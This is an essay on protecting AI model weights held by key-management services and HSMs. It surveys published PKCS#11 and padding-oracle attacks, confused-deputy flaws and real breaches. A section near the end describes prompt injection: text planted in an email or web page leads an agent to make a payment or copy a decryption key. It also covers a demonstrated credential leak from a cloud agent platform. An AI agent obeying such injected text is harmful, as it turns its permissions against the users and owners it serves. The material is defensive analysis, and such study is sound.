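The most popular standard interface for HSMs is PKCS#11, which dates from 1995. Programs that use it normally refer to keys by handles, which do not reveal the key values. Each key also has attributes, settings that determine what the device may do with it. The device will not output a "sensitive" key in readable form. It may output an "extractable" key wrapped (encrypted) under another key, so that the owner can back up the key or move it to a second device. Other attributes let a key wrap, unwrap, encrypt or decrypt.

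*On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) showed that these settings can undermine each other. Suppose the target key k₁ is sensitive but extractable, and a second key k₂ may both wrap keys and decrypt data. A caller can have the device wrap k₁ under k₂, producing c = E(k₂, k₁), and then submit c as ordinary data to be decrypted. The device returns D(k₂, c) = k₁ in plaintext. The rules allow both requests, and the device cannot detect that the data it is decrypting is a key.

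This attack works only on an extractable key, so, as Clulow noted, it didn't contradict the standard's promise to protect keys that are both sensitive and unextractable. Two of his other attacks did contradict it. One of them uses a command that derives new keys from old ones to create 2¹⁶ keys, each differing from the target in a known way. Searching for any of them recovers a 56-bit key for DES, an old cipher, after about 2³⁹ attempts instead of 2⁵⁵. A 256-bit root key like the developer's would still take about 2²³⁹ attempts, so this attack doesn't threaten it.

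Forbidding any key to have both the wrap and decrypt attributes isn't enough, because a caller can change the attributes between the wrap request and the decrypt request. The caller can also import one wrapped key twice with different attributes, because nothing in the wrapped key records what it was for. The Ca' Foscari Security Group in Venice tested three repairs on a software imitation of a token (a small device that stores keys). One rejected conflicting attributes, another made attributes permanent, and the third stored a key's attributes when wrapping it and checked them when unwrapping it. Each repair stopped only one of the three versions of the attack, so a secure token needed all three repairs.

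### How many commercial tokens failed

Researchers from Venice and the French institute INRIA then built Tookan, a program that looks for such attacks automatically. It probes a token to find out which commands work, builds a model of the token, searches the model for sequences of commands that reveal a key, and tries them on the real device. Focardi (2010) reported in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* that 9 of 17 commercial tokens were vulnerable. Steel (2011), in a talk of the same title, raised the count to 10 of 18. Aladdin, Bull, Gemalto, RSA and Siemens were among the makers of tokens that revealed keys, according to the Ca' Foscari Security Group (2010).

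The other eight tokens had severely restricted functionality, so no device in the survey both offered a full set of commands and resisted the attacks.

The survey is more than 15 years old and covered tokens and smartcards, which are much simpler than a data centre's HSMs, but the weakness is in the standard itself. Focardi and Luccio argue that cloud services have made it more serious. The owner of an on-premises HSM could disable risky commands or use the manufacturer's own interface, whereas a cloud HSM offers a standard interface that has to suit every customer.

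A developer who uses an ordinary KMS is less exposed than one who rents a dedicated cluster of HSMs. With a KMS, a thief who has the inference service's credential can make only the few kinds of request that the policy allows, and the policy need not allow wrapping the root key under another key. With a dedicated cluster, every program with a login may be able to send PKCS#11 commands.

### Learning a key from error messages

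Restricting callers to the unwrap command doesn't solve the problem either. In 2012, Bardou, Focardi and colleagues recovered keys from commercial devices with that command alone (*Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*).

Their main attack exploits padding. RSA, a common public-key cipher, encrypts blocks as long as its key, or 128 bytes for a 1024-bit key, so a device that wraps a 16-byte key has to fill the rest of the block. In an older format, PKCS#1 v1.5, the padded block must start with the bytes 0 and 2. A device checks this after decrypting the block, and if it reports a failure, the caller learns something about the hidden contents. Cryptographers call such a device a padding oracle.

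Daniel Bleichenbacher published the basic method in 1998. RSA allows anyone to multiply the hidden number m by a chosen number s without decrypting it. If the altered ciphertext passes the check, the attacker knows that

2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B

where n is the public modulus, B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes. Each success narrows the range of possible values until only one is left.

An attacker needs fewer attempts to extract a device's contents when its check is lenient, because more blocks pass. About one random block in 65,536 starts with the right two bytes. The standard format also requires the next eight bytes to be non-zero and a zero to follow somewhere after them, so only about one in 183,000 passes.

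For the standard check, Bardou and colleagues cut the median number of queries from about 163,000 to 14,501. Their attack needed a median of 3,768 against the most lenient devices. The median rose to 12.5 million against a device that also checked the length of the key and gave the same error for every failure.

The researchers tested eight tokens and smartcards and broke five. The table gives median attack times for keys stored permanently on the device and for keys that last one session.

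| Device | Permanent key | Temporary key |
|---|---|---|
| Aladdin eToken Pro | 21 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Gemalto Cyberflex | 92 minutes | Not applicable |
| RSA SecurID 800 | 13 minutes | Not applicable |
| SafeNet iKey 2032 | 88 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Siemens CardOS | 21 minutes | 89 seconds |

The other three were not necessarily better designed, because two makes of token implemented the padding check so loosely or incorrectly that their error messages didn't reveal enough.

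The team couldn't afford a full-size HSM, which cost about €20,000, so it estimated how long an attack on one would take. The speed that makes an HSM useful to a bank also helps an attacker. At more than 1,000 decryptions a second, the attack would defeat even the strictest check in a little over three hours.

A padding oracle reveals the wrapped key but not the key that unwraps it. In the running example, a thief would get a data key while the root key stayed inside the module. The root key would be at risk if a backup copy of it were wrapped in the old format, since a thief could attack that copy in the same way.

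The fix is encryption that detects any change to the ciphertext. AWS already wraps data keys this way, and its HSMs check an authentication tag before they return anything. For RSA, a newer padding format called OAEP prevents Bleichenbacher's attack if the same key doesn't also accept the old format. The RSA token supported both, so Bardou and colleagues recovered a key wrapped with OAEP by using the old format's padding check, which added only a few hundred seconds.

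### Flaws in the device's own software

An HSM also runs software, which can have the same kinds of bugs as any other program. Bedrune and Campana, two researchers at the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, described such a case in *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019). They examined an HSM on a card that plugs into a server, and assumed that the attacker controlled the server but had no login for the HSM.

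Researchers sent an HSM card large numbers of malformed requests and found 14 vulnerabilities. One let them run their own code on the HSM with full privileges. They copied its encrypted storage and the key that protected it, then decrypted all its secrets on another machine. The device protected every slot with the same key, so separating workloads by slot would not have limited a customer's loss. The researchers also bypassed the firmware signature check and installed a backdoor that survived restarts and official updates.

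Bedrune and Campana didn't name the manufacturer, but CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, reported that Gemalto had confirmed the affected model was its SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. Gemalto had patched the flaws by June 2019. The researchers warned that an attacker might reinstall the old firmware and exploit the flaws again, since the card didn't verify its software at startup. An owner who suspected an earlier intrusion couldn't rely on the update to clean the device.

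The HSM had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, as CERT-EU pointed out, so the case supports NIST's warning about relying on validation. The rival manufacturer Entrust (2019) said its own nShield HSMs were not vulnerable because they load only signed software and verify the signature each time. Entrust was assessing its own products, and Bedrune and Campana left open whether other vendors had similar problems. Their study is strong evidence about one model, whose firmware used a 2009 version of Linux.

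Using a cloud KMS would make this attack much harder for someone who had stolen the developer's credentials, because the HSM's host server belongs to the cloud company. A developer with an HSM in its own server room doesn't have that separation, so an intruder who took over the host could have taken the root key.

An earlier study, *Unwrapping the Chrysalis* (Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch, 2004), shows what an administrator might do. It examined the Luna CA3, a removable card that certificate authorities used to store private keys. The card was certified at Level 3 under the first version of FIPS 140. It could clone its keys onto another genuine Luna for backup, but the manufacturer documented no way to extract them in readable form.

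The team opened a broken card and found none of the protective resin they had expected. The physical work took less than a day. Understanding the software, about 1,700 pages when converted to readable instructions, brought the total to seven months. They found an undocumented function that let the card's administrator, or Security Officer, change how the card checked that a recipient was genuine. Their own program could then pose as a second Luna card and receive the private keys.

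This required the Security Officer's authorisation, and Bond and colleagues presented the work partly as a way for owners to move their keys to another manufacturer's product. But a dishonest Security Officer could have used the backup function to take a copy of the root key, which the hardware boundary is supposed to prevent. A developer can't easily do without backups, because losing the root key would make every checkpoint unreadable.

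### Repairs to the interface

The simplest protection is to make the root key unextractable when the HSM generates it. PKCS#11 doesn't allow anyone to reverse that setting, so Clulow's wrap-then-decrypt attack can't start.

For keys that have to move between devices, Clulow recommended binding a key's attributes to its wrapped form, so that nobody could import it for a different purpose. In *How to wrap it up* (2019), Dax, Künnemann and colleagues proposed a formally verified version of this authenticated wrapping for PKCS#11. In December 2023, members of OASIS, which maintains PKCS#11, were still discussing the wording of functions for authenticated wrapping.

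Focardi and Luccio worked out how to use the existing standard safely. Their configuration relies on an attribute that lets the HSM wrap a key only under keys that the Security Officer has marked as trusted. They divide users into the Security Officer, Key Managers who create the trusted keys, and normal users, whose logins the production programs hold. The inference service would be a normal user. There are five rules:

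1. Every sensitive key must either be unextractable or allow wrapping only under trusted keys.
2. The Security Officer may mark a key as trusted only if a Key Manager generated it for that purpose.
3. These wrapping keys may wrap and unwrap other keys, but never encrypt or decrypt data.
4. The wrapping keys must be unextractable.
5. The HSM must generate the wrapping keys itself, because an imported key might exist elsewhere with other attributes.

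The third rule blocks wrap-then-decrypt, and the last two block the versions of that attack that import a second copy of a wrapping key. Normal users keep the full set of commands. Focardi and Luccio show how to apply the rules in AWS CloudHSM, a service that gives customers their own HSMs. CloudHSM lets a key's owner share the key with other users who can't change its attributes.

They checked the configuration with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property for every possible sequence of events or produces an attack as a counterexample. It proved that an attacker who controls any number of normal users, with unlimited keys and sessions, never learns the value of a key in three groups:

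- keys that the Security Officer has marked as trusted;
- keys that were unextractable from the start;
- keys that, from the start, allowed wrapping only under trusted keys.

The whole proof took about 90 seconds on a 2018 laptop. To simplify it, Focardi and Luccio gave the attacker free use of some keys that a real attacker would have to work to obtain. This strengthens the result, because a configuration that resists the more powerful attacker also resists the real one.

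The proof assumes that the Security Officer and Key Managers follow the rules and that no attacker has their logins. It also assumes that only a key's owner can change its attributes, apart from the trusted mark. The model covers symmetric encryption and key wrapping, which are a significant part of PKCS#11 but not all of it. Focardi and Luccio expect the rules to protect the entire interface, but they haven't proved this.

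The model also assumes that encryption is perfect and that the HSM implements the standard faithfully, so it can't find a padding oracle or a bug like the ones in the Gemalto card. It leaves out the manufacturer's own mechanisms for copying keys between HSMs, the kind of function that was compromised in the Luna. Under the fourth rule, a developer would have to rely on such a mechanism to back up the wrapping keys.

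### Why a faultless interface still unwraps the data key

Even a complete proof that no key can escape would say nothing about who may have data decrypted. The usual definition of security for a system that decrypts on request, called security against chosen-ciphertext attack, leaves the same gap. It takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertexts.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. A referee encrypts one of them at random and hands over the result, c*.
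3. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, but not of c* itself.
4. The attacker guesses which message c* contains.

An encryption scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has a probability noticeably above one half of guessing which of two messages a ciphertext c* encrypts. The old RSA padding fails this test because altered versions of c* gradually reveal its contents.

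Suppose the policy lets a thief unwrap only the data key for model 7. If the scheme passes, the thief could submit thousands of altered versions of model 8's wrapped key and learn nothing useful from the replies.

The third step has to exclude c*, since otherwise the attacker could ask for its decryption and win against any scheme. But a thief with the inference service's credential isn't bound by that exclusion. The wrapped data key stored beside the checkpoint plays the role of c*, and the policy allows the service, and so the thief, to submit it for decryption.

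Focardi and Luccio write that even when the keys in their own configuration are secure, "we do not have any guarantee about data security" once an attacker can use the interface.

PKCS#11's unwrap command can also keep the data key inside the HSM, since it stores the unwrapped key there and returns only a handle. But the HSM would then have to decrypt the weights itself, which is impractical for a terabyte checkpoint.

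RSA made a similar point when Bardou and colleagues reported the flaw in its token. The company agreed that the padding attack worked but called it "unnecessary", because anyone able to carry it out could already unwrap the key and read it. The researchers replied that an attacker might reach the unwrap command only indirectly, for example through a network protocol, without knowing the token's PIN. That is a good reason to fix the padding, but the fix wouldn't stop a thief who holds the inference service's credential.

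## Whether a trusted service can be made to unwrap for the wrong party

If an inference service loads models on request, a thief may be able to ask for one and have the service unwrap the data key with its own permission, without stealing the service's credential. Security engineers call such a service a confused deputy, meaning a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The KMS receives a genuine request from the real service, so a policy can prevent the theft only if it also takes account of the person behind the request.

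### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX, where the statistics file was.

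The billing records were in SYSX too. A user who knew the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and let it overwrite the file.

Hardy explains why checking file names would not have solved this. Preventing the compiler from writing to other directories would have removed a useful feature. Blocking writes to SYSX would also have been difficult, because the directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code and some users could legitimately write there. A ban on writing to the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

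Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own special permission. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command that let programs choose, so an attempt to open the billing file under the user's authority would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions for things other than files.

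Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who was not allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to do this in Unix. A launcher program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which never handles the file's name.

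Hardy's company sold KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, so he had an interest in recommending them. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from systems that check callers against access rules.

A cloud KMS mostly works in the second way. It checks the caller against a set of rules. The wrapped data key has the same role as the file name in Hardy's story. It identifies what to decrypt but doesn't show that the person who asked is entitled to it.

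### Deputies that work for many customers

A company that works for many customers can also become a confused deputy. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a fictional firm, Example Corp, that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Suppose instead that Example Corp hosts AI models, and the developer lets it use a role in the developer's cloud account with permission to unwrap the data key for the 1 TB checkpoint.

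1. The developer gives Example Corp the role's name, and Example Corp uses it to get temporary credentials.
2. A rival signs up with Example Corp and gives the name of the developer's role as its own. Role names aren't secret, and the rival may have guessed it.
3. The rival asks Example Corp to run the model in "its" account.
4. Example Corp uses the developer's role, unwraps the data key and runs the developer's model for the rival.

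AWS's defence is an external ID. Example Corp assigns the developer the number 12345 and the rival 67890. The developer then adds a condition to the role so that nobody can take it on without sending 12345. When Example Corp acts for the rival, it always sends 67890, so AWS refuses to let it take on the developer's role. The rival gains nothing by learning the developer's number, because Example Corp decides which number to send. AWS says that Example Corp must issue the numbers, because a rival who could choose its own would choose 12345.

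AWS's services can be deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in a cloud account, can write its logs to a storage bucket in another account. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write unconditionally, anyone who knows the bucket's name can set up CloudTrail in their own account and send logs to that bucket, because the policy authorises CloudTrail regardless of who configured it.

Requests from AWS services therefore include details of whom the service is acting for, and the bucket's owner can add a condition that checks those details.

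| Condition | Whom the service may act for |
|---|---|
| aws:SourceArn | One resource, such as a particular CloudTrail log |
| aws:SourceAccount | One cloud account |
| aws:SourceOrgID | One organisation |
| aws:SourceOrgPaths | One part of an organisation |

A company can also apply these checks to all its accounts with a central policy, so it doesn't depend on every bucket owner to remember them.

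AWS has an additional safeguard for encryption keys. When a customer grants an AWS service use of a KMS key, KMS also uses the encryption context of the particular resource. The virtual disk service, for example, uses each disk's ID as the context.

### What encryption context binds

AES-GCM treats the encryption context, the label on a wrapped data key, as additional authenticated data. It leaves the label readable but includes it when computing the tag that detects tampering.

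Suppose the KMS wraps a data key D with the context A, producing a ciphertext c and a tag t that depends on c, A and the secret key. If a caller later submits c and t with a context A′, the HSM recomputes the tag from c and A′. It returns D only if the new tag equals t, so in practice A′ must equal A.

Ramesh's *The Case for Context* gives an example of a mistake that context prevents. A shared service that can decrypt data for several applications routes a ciphertext meant for application A into application B's work. Without a context, decryption succeeds because the service has permission to use the key. With a context, decryption fails if the service supplies B's label. Ramesh, who develops software at AWS, presents context as an addition to access controls, not a replacement for them.

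Google's and Microsoft's key services also support additional authenticated data. Google's service doesn't store the value, so the customer must be able to reproduce it. Ramesh warns that losing the context is equivalent to losing the key. The developer should therefore choose a label that is unlikely to change, such as a model number. AWS points out that if the context includes a file's path, moving or renaming the file makes decryption fail. This helps detect tampering, but it could also stop a model from loading after someone reorganizes the storage.

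The label isn't secret, but someone who reads "model=20" in a log still needs permission to send an unwrap request with that label. The protection therefore depends on who can set the label.

The table explains, line by line, an AWS example of a key policy that requires a particular label.

| Line | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allow | The rule gives permission. |
| Principal | A role called RoleForExampleApp | Only requests made under this role qualify. |
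| Action | kms:Decrypt | The role may decrypt with the key, but this rule doesn't let it wrap new keys or edit the policy. |
| Resource | * | In a key policy, the asterisk means the key that the policy belongs to. |
| Condition | The context's AppName equals ExampleApp | The permission applies only if the request includes this exact label. |

The Principal line names the role that makes the request. No line identifies the person the role is acting for, so this policy would not have prevented the failure at Tymshare, where a user's request led a compiler to overwrite a billing file that the compiler had permission to write.

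The developer could similarly restrict a grant so that it works only with the label "model=7", and withdraw it when the job ends. This is a little like one of Hardy's capabilities, but the permission belongs to the role, so a role that handles several people's requests at the same time could use the grant for any of them.

### A user asks for the frontier model

Suppose the developer with twenty checkpoints runs a platform for its research staff. A program called the loader takes a model's name from a staff member and starts that model on their research server. The loader's role may unwrap all twenty data keys, and each key's encryption context is its model's number. Dana, a researcher, is allowed to use model 7, a small model, but not model 20, the company's frontier model.

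1. Dana logs in and asks the loader for model 20.
2. The loader confirms that Dana is an employee, but doesn't check which models she may use.
3. The loader fetches the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key. It copies the model number from Dana's request into the context, which becomes "model=20".
4. The KMS confirms that the loader's role may decrypt with any of the twenty labels.
5. The HSM finds that the label matches the wrapped key, and the KMS returns the data key.
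6. The loader decrypts the frontier model's weights on Dana's server.

The encryption context did not stop her because her request determined both the wrapped key that the loader fetched and the label it sent, so the two had to match. The log entry lists the loader and model 20, as it would for a request from an authorized colleague.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that fits this case. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

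(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

Here the pair (loader, model 20) is in R, but (Dana, model 20) is not. A safe system would unwrap the key only if both pairs were in R.

The developer could have the loader look up Dana's permissions before it does anything. That would work, but every part of the loader that can start a model would need the same check, and Hardy's compiler shows how easily a later change can make correct code unsafe. It is safer to make the KMS enforce Dana's permissions:

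1. The developer wraps the data key for model 7 with the label "tier=small" and the one for model 20 with "tier=frontier".
2. When Dana logs in, the company's login service gives her a signed token that includes "tier=small".
3. The loader exchanges the token for a temporary credential, and AWS copies the tier from the token to the credential as a tag.
4. The key policy allows decryption only if the tier in the encryption context equals the tier on the credential.
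5. The developer removes the loader's own permission to decrypt.

If Dana asks for model 20 now, the loader can't unwrap its data key whatever label it sends.

| Label the loader sends | Policy check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tier=frontier | Fails, because Dana's credential has tier=small | KMS refuses the request |
| tier=small | Passes | Decryption fails, because the key is bound to tier=frontier |
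| None | Fails, because the label is missing | KMS refuses the request |

As with the external ID, the value that matters comes from someone other than the requester, and Dana can't change it without invalidating the signature on her token. This also resolves much of Hardy's complaint, because the loader now uses the user's authority for the user's request.

The arrangement still depends on the login service and on whoever can edit the key policy. It is safer than a loader that can unwrap all twenty keys at any time, but an intruder who took over the loader could wait for someone with access to the frontier model to log in, then use that person's temporary credential. Running the loader in a trusted execution environment would not have stopped Dana in the original design, because attestation would only have confirmed that the approved loader was running, and the approved loader made the mistake.

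It also requires a person to start each request. When one of the 2,000 production servers restarts at night, nobody has told it to, and the model it loads will serve every customer. Each production model can instead have its own role with permission for one data key. The weights are then already in memory when customers send questions, so the service must check their permissions at that point.

### When the ciphertext chooses the root key

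In the loader example, the user's request selected the data key. In 2020, Thai Duong of Google's security team found that an attacker could sometimes select the root key too by altering the ciphertext. GCVE's *PYSEC-2020-261* (2020) reproduces his advisory on AWS KMS and the AWS Encryption SDK, a software library for envelope encryption.

A key that AWS KMS has wrapped includes an internal identifier for its root key, so the caller doesn't have to name the root key when unwrapping. Duong located this identifier and replaced it with another root key's. KMS then tried to decrypt with the other root key.

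This led to two attacks. In both, the attacker creates a root key that anyone may use, then intercepts a ciphertext on its way to the victim.

- **Information leak.** The attacker swaps the identifier. The victim's decryption fails, but AWS logs the attempt in the attacker's account, including the victim's account number, IP address and encryption context.
- **Forgery.** The attacker replaces the whole ciphertext with one encrypted under the attacker's own root key. The victim decrypts it successfully, as if it came from a trusted sender.

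Both attacks work only if the victim has permission to use the attacker's root key. An identity policy that lets a role decrypt with "*" grants that permission, because the asterisk there means any key. AWS's policy editor allowed such policies, but Duong didn't know how common they were.

The forgery could make a developer's inference server load weights that an attacker had chosen. Requiring an encryption context wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the information leak would reveal which label to use, and the attacker could put it on the forged ciphertext. Both attacks threaten the integrity of the model that users receive, but neither lets the attacker read the developer's weights.

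Duong's third finding was that one ciphertext could decrypt to different contents for different recipients. The SDK can wrap a data key for each recipient, but an attacker could wrap a different data key for each. AES-GCM's tag is supposed to reveal a wrong key, but the same tag can be valid under more than one key. Albertini, Duong and colleagues (2020), in *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*, call the missing property key commitment and note that ciphers of this kind were not designed to provide it.

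For a block of data B₁, the attacker adds a second block B₂ chosen so that the tags under the two keys are equal:

B₁H³ + B₂H² + LH + J = B₁H′³ + B₂H′² + LH′ + J′

H and J come from one key, H′ and J′ from the other, and L encodes the length of the data. The attacker created both keys and so knows everything except B₂, which takes one line of algebra to find. (The arithmetic uses a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements.)

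Matching the tags is easy, but controlling what both recipients read is harder. Duong estimated that making the first bit of the two messages differ would take only a few attempts. According to AWS's *Improved client-side encryption*, finding keys that give two specific messages means trying random keys, which takes too much computation except for messages of a few bytes. An attacker who tried this with a 1 TB checkpoint could probably give one data centre a working model and another noise, which the second would notice quickly.

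AWS fixed the problems in version 2.0.0 of the SDK. The library now always specifies which root key the KMS should use, and developers can give it a list of trusted keys, which it checks before it contacts the KMS. AWS explains that specifying the key isn't enough, because the program might specify an untrusted one. Version 2.0 also adds key commitment by default, so only one data key can decrypt a given message. This made the new format incompatible with earlier versions, and customers had to migrate.

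Programs that call the KMS directly don't get these protections automatically. AWS advises developers of such programs to specify the root key in every request and to list permitted keys by name in production policies.

### AI agents as deputies

An AI agent can be a harder deputy to control than the loader because it chooses its actions partly based on text it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into a web page or an email, and if the agent follows them, it uses its own permissions on the attacker's behalf.

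David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can't fix prompt injection the way they fixed earlier attacks that disguised instructions as data. A database can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls these models an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends designing systems so that a successful injection does limited damage.

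*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an injection can pass through several agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't tell it that the user authorised only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The tool can verify which agent called it, but it can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

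In October 2026, the security company Zenity Labs published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. According to KIberblick's *AgentCorruption* (2026), anyone who could chat with one publicly accessible agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including its source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys.

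The keys in the attack were API keys, which are credentials for logging in to other services, not the root keys or data keys that protect model weights. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, so it shows what an attacker could have done, not that anyone did it. The agent acted as a confused deputy only in the first step, when it gave its credentials to a stranger. After that, the attacker could use them directly, as with any stolen credential.

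KIberblick reports that AWS made the first step harder in February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the overly broad default role between June and the end of September. AWS doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. I think the breadth of the role matters most for anyone protecting weights, because an agent whose role could unwrap the frontier model's data key would have exposed that permission too.

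Tying permissions to the original user, as in Dana's case, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a colleague who is entitled to model 20 asks an agent to evaluate it and to read some web pages for background. One page contains instructions to copy the data key into a public file. The KMS would still unwrap the key for the agent, because the credential has the right tier, the label matches, and the colleague did ask for model 20.

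*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* wouldn't count this as a confused deputy attack, since its definition requires a user who lacks permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any agent steered by injected text towards an attacker's goal. It proposes that a system should be able to trace every agent's authority cryptographically to a permission that a person granted. That would help with the invoices, where the user granted only read access, but not with the colleague, who did grant access to the frontier model.

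David C suggests that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a public discussion between two developers. An agent that had read a stranger's web page would lose access to the KMS until it restarted without the page. The rule would make some useful agents impractical, but a company could reasonably accept that for the few agents that work with frontier weights.

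Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, take a less restrictive approach. Their system, Omega, runs agents in a TEE and checks each action against a policy before allowing it. The policy engine runs outside the agent, so injected text can't switch it off. Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log. In their tests, it prevented a range of known attacks on agents' tools. For example, a policy could forbid an agent to write to a public file after it had loaded a model, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand.

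The developer can also keep the data key from the agent. The colleague's agent only needs to send questions to model 20 and read its answers, so a separate loader can unwrap the key and start the model. An injected instruction could still misuse the model, but the agent would have no key to copy. If the agent's role has no permission to decrypt, any request it makes to the KMS to unwrap the key would fail and be logged. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, so a security team that watched for these failures might catch an attack early.

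## What recorded breaches show about stolen and misused keys

In four breaches between 2011 and 2023, intruders forged signatures or read encrypted data at organisations that had taken some care to protect their keys. At the Dutch company DigiNotar, an intruder used keys that never left their HSM. At Capital One and LastPass, intruders took over an identity that could decrypt the data. At Microsoft, they obtained a copy of the key.

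### DigiNotar's HSM signed for an intruder

Web browsers around the world trusted website certificates signed by DigiNotar, a certificate authority. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs in a secured room, on a part of its network not directly reachable from the internet.

In July 2011, an intruder used those keys to sign at least 531 false certificates. Someone then used a false certificate for Google's websites to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) at the security company Fox-IT reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*.

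1. On 17 June, the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws.
2. Over the next 12 days, the intruder moved into the office network.
3. On 1 July, the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates by tunnelling through machines already under their control.
4. On 2 July, the intruder began experimenting with the certificate software.
5. On 10 July, the software issued the first false certificate.

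According to SANS, a security training organisation, Fox-IT's interim report found that one user name and password opened all the certificate servers. The password was weak enough to guess.

An intruder who controlled a server also needed an active key, because the HSM would sign only with a key that an employee had activated with a smartcard. DigiNotar had no records of these activations, but many of the servers automatically published signed lists of revoked certificates, which required active keys. An intruder on such a server could send the HSM a request and get a valid signature.

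Timestamps on some HSM software suggest that the intruder may also have tried to use the HSM directly, but this is weak evidence because the files matched the manufacturer's originals.

The intruder compromised all eight certificate servers, including one that handled certificates for retail card payments. Investigators could rule out that this server had issued false certificates, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion.

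DigiNotar's intruder was in the same position as someone who controls the developer's inference server. The keys stayed in the HSM, and the damage came from the false certificates it signed with them. DigiNotar could revoke a false certificate once it knew about it, but a developer can't recall a data key that a thief has copied.

DigiNotar also couldn't determine everything the intruder had signed. The certificate software kept its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder deleted or altered records. The HSMs kept their own logs, but only briefly, and erased them whenever they were switched off. DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to send these logs to a separate server. Investigators found serial numbers that matched no known certificate, including that of the false Google certificate, so nobody could trust any certificate from the affected servers, and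 DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

A cloud KMS keeps its log away from the servers that call it, so an intruder who controlled only an inference server couldn't erase the evidence this way.

### Capital One's encryption opened for the wrong caller

The US bank Capital One announced in July 2019 that an outsider had copied data on about 106 million people from its cloud storage. The intruder had exploited a misconfigured firewall on one of the bank's servers, using it as a confused deputy to get the credentials of the server's role. That role could read the bank's files.

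Capital One had encrypted the files, but it acknowledged that the intruder's access also made it possible to decrypt the data. Server-side encryption protects data from someone who steals a disk, but the storage service decrypts the data for any authorised caller, including an intruder using a role's stolen credentials.

The bank did not explain in its announcement how it managed its keys. An HSM would probably have made no difference, because it would have unwrapped the data keys for a role entitled to use them.

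Most of the Social Security numbers stayed protected because Capital One had replaced them with substitute values, using a different method and different keys from those it used for the files as a whole. The intruder got about 140,000 of the numbers, a small fraction of the total.

### Four LastPass engineers had the key

LastPass makes software that stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022, it kept backups of its customer database in AWS's S3 storage service. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), issued by Britain's data protection regulator, lists what someone needed to read them:

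- an AWS access key, which gave permission to reach the files;
- a storage key, which LastPass supplied to AWS to encrypt the backups and kept in encrypted form in a repository of source code;
- a decryption key for the storage key, which LastPass kept in the work vaults of four senior engineers.

This was server-side encryption with a key provided by the customer. It was stricter than encryption that lets anyone with permission to read a file decrypt it, because a thief with only the AWS access key could not have read the files.

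In August 2022, an intruder took over a LastPass developer's laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 code repositories. The copied files included the encrypted storage key. LastPass replaced the secrets the intruder could read, then the AWS access keys. It believed the storage key was safe because the key needed to decrypt it was in only four vaults.

But an intruder had already broken into the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known high-risk flaw in its version of Plex, a media streaming program. The intruder installed software that recorded the engineer's keystrokes and captured the master password to the vault. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, so one password opened both. The intruder got past the second login check with a stolen browser cookie that marked the device as trusted.

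Replacing the AWS access keys didn't stop the theft, because the intruder could get the new ones from the engineer's vault. The intruder copied the backup database between 19 August and 22 September.

LastPass said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that the intruder went after the engineers because the security of its data centres made the production systems harder to attack. Four people is a much smaller group than the 20 whom RAND would allow to copy model weights at Level 3, but LastPass let the four open their work vaults on personal computers that it did not manage. The ICO fined the company £1,228,283 for this and for letting employees link their vaults.

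TechFinitive's *LastPass Hack* quotes LastPass as saying that valid credentials made the theft in the second intrusion hard to tell from legitimate activity.

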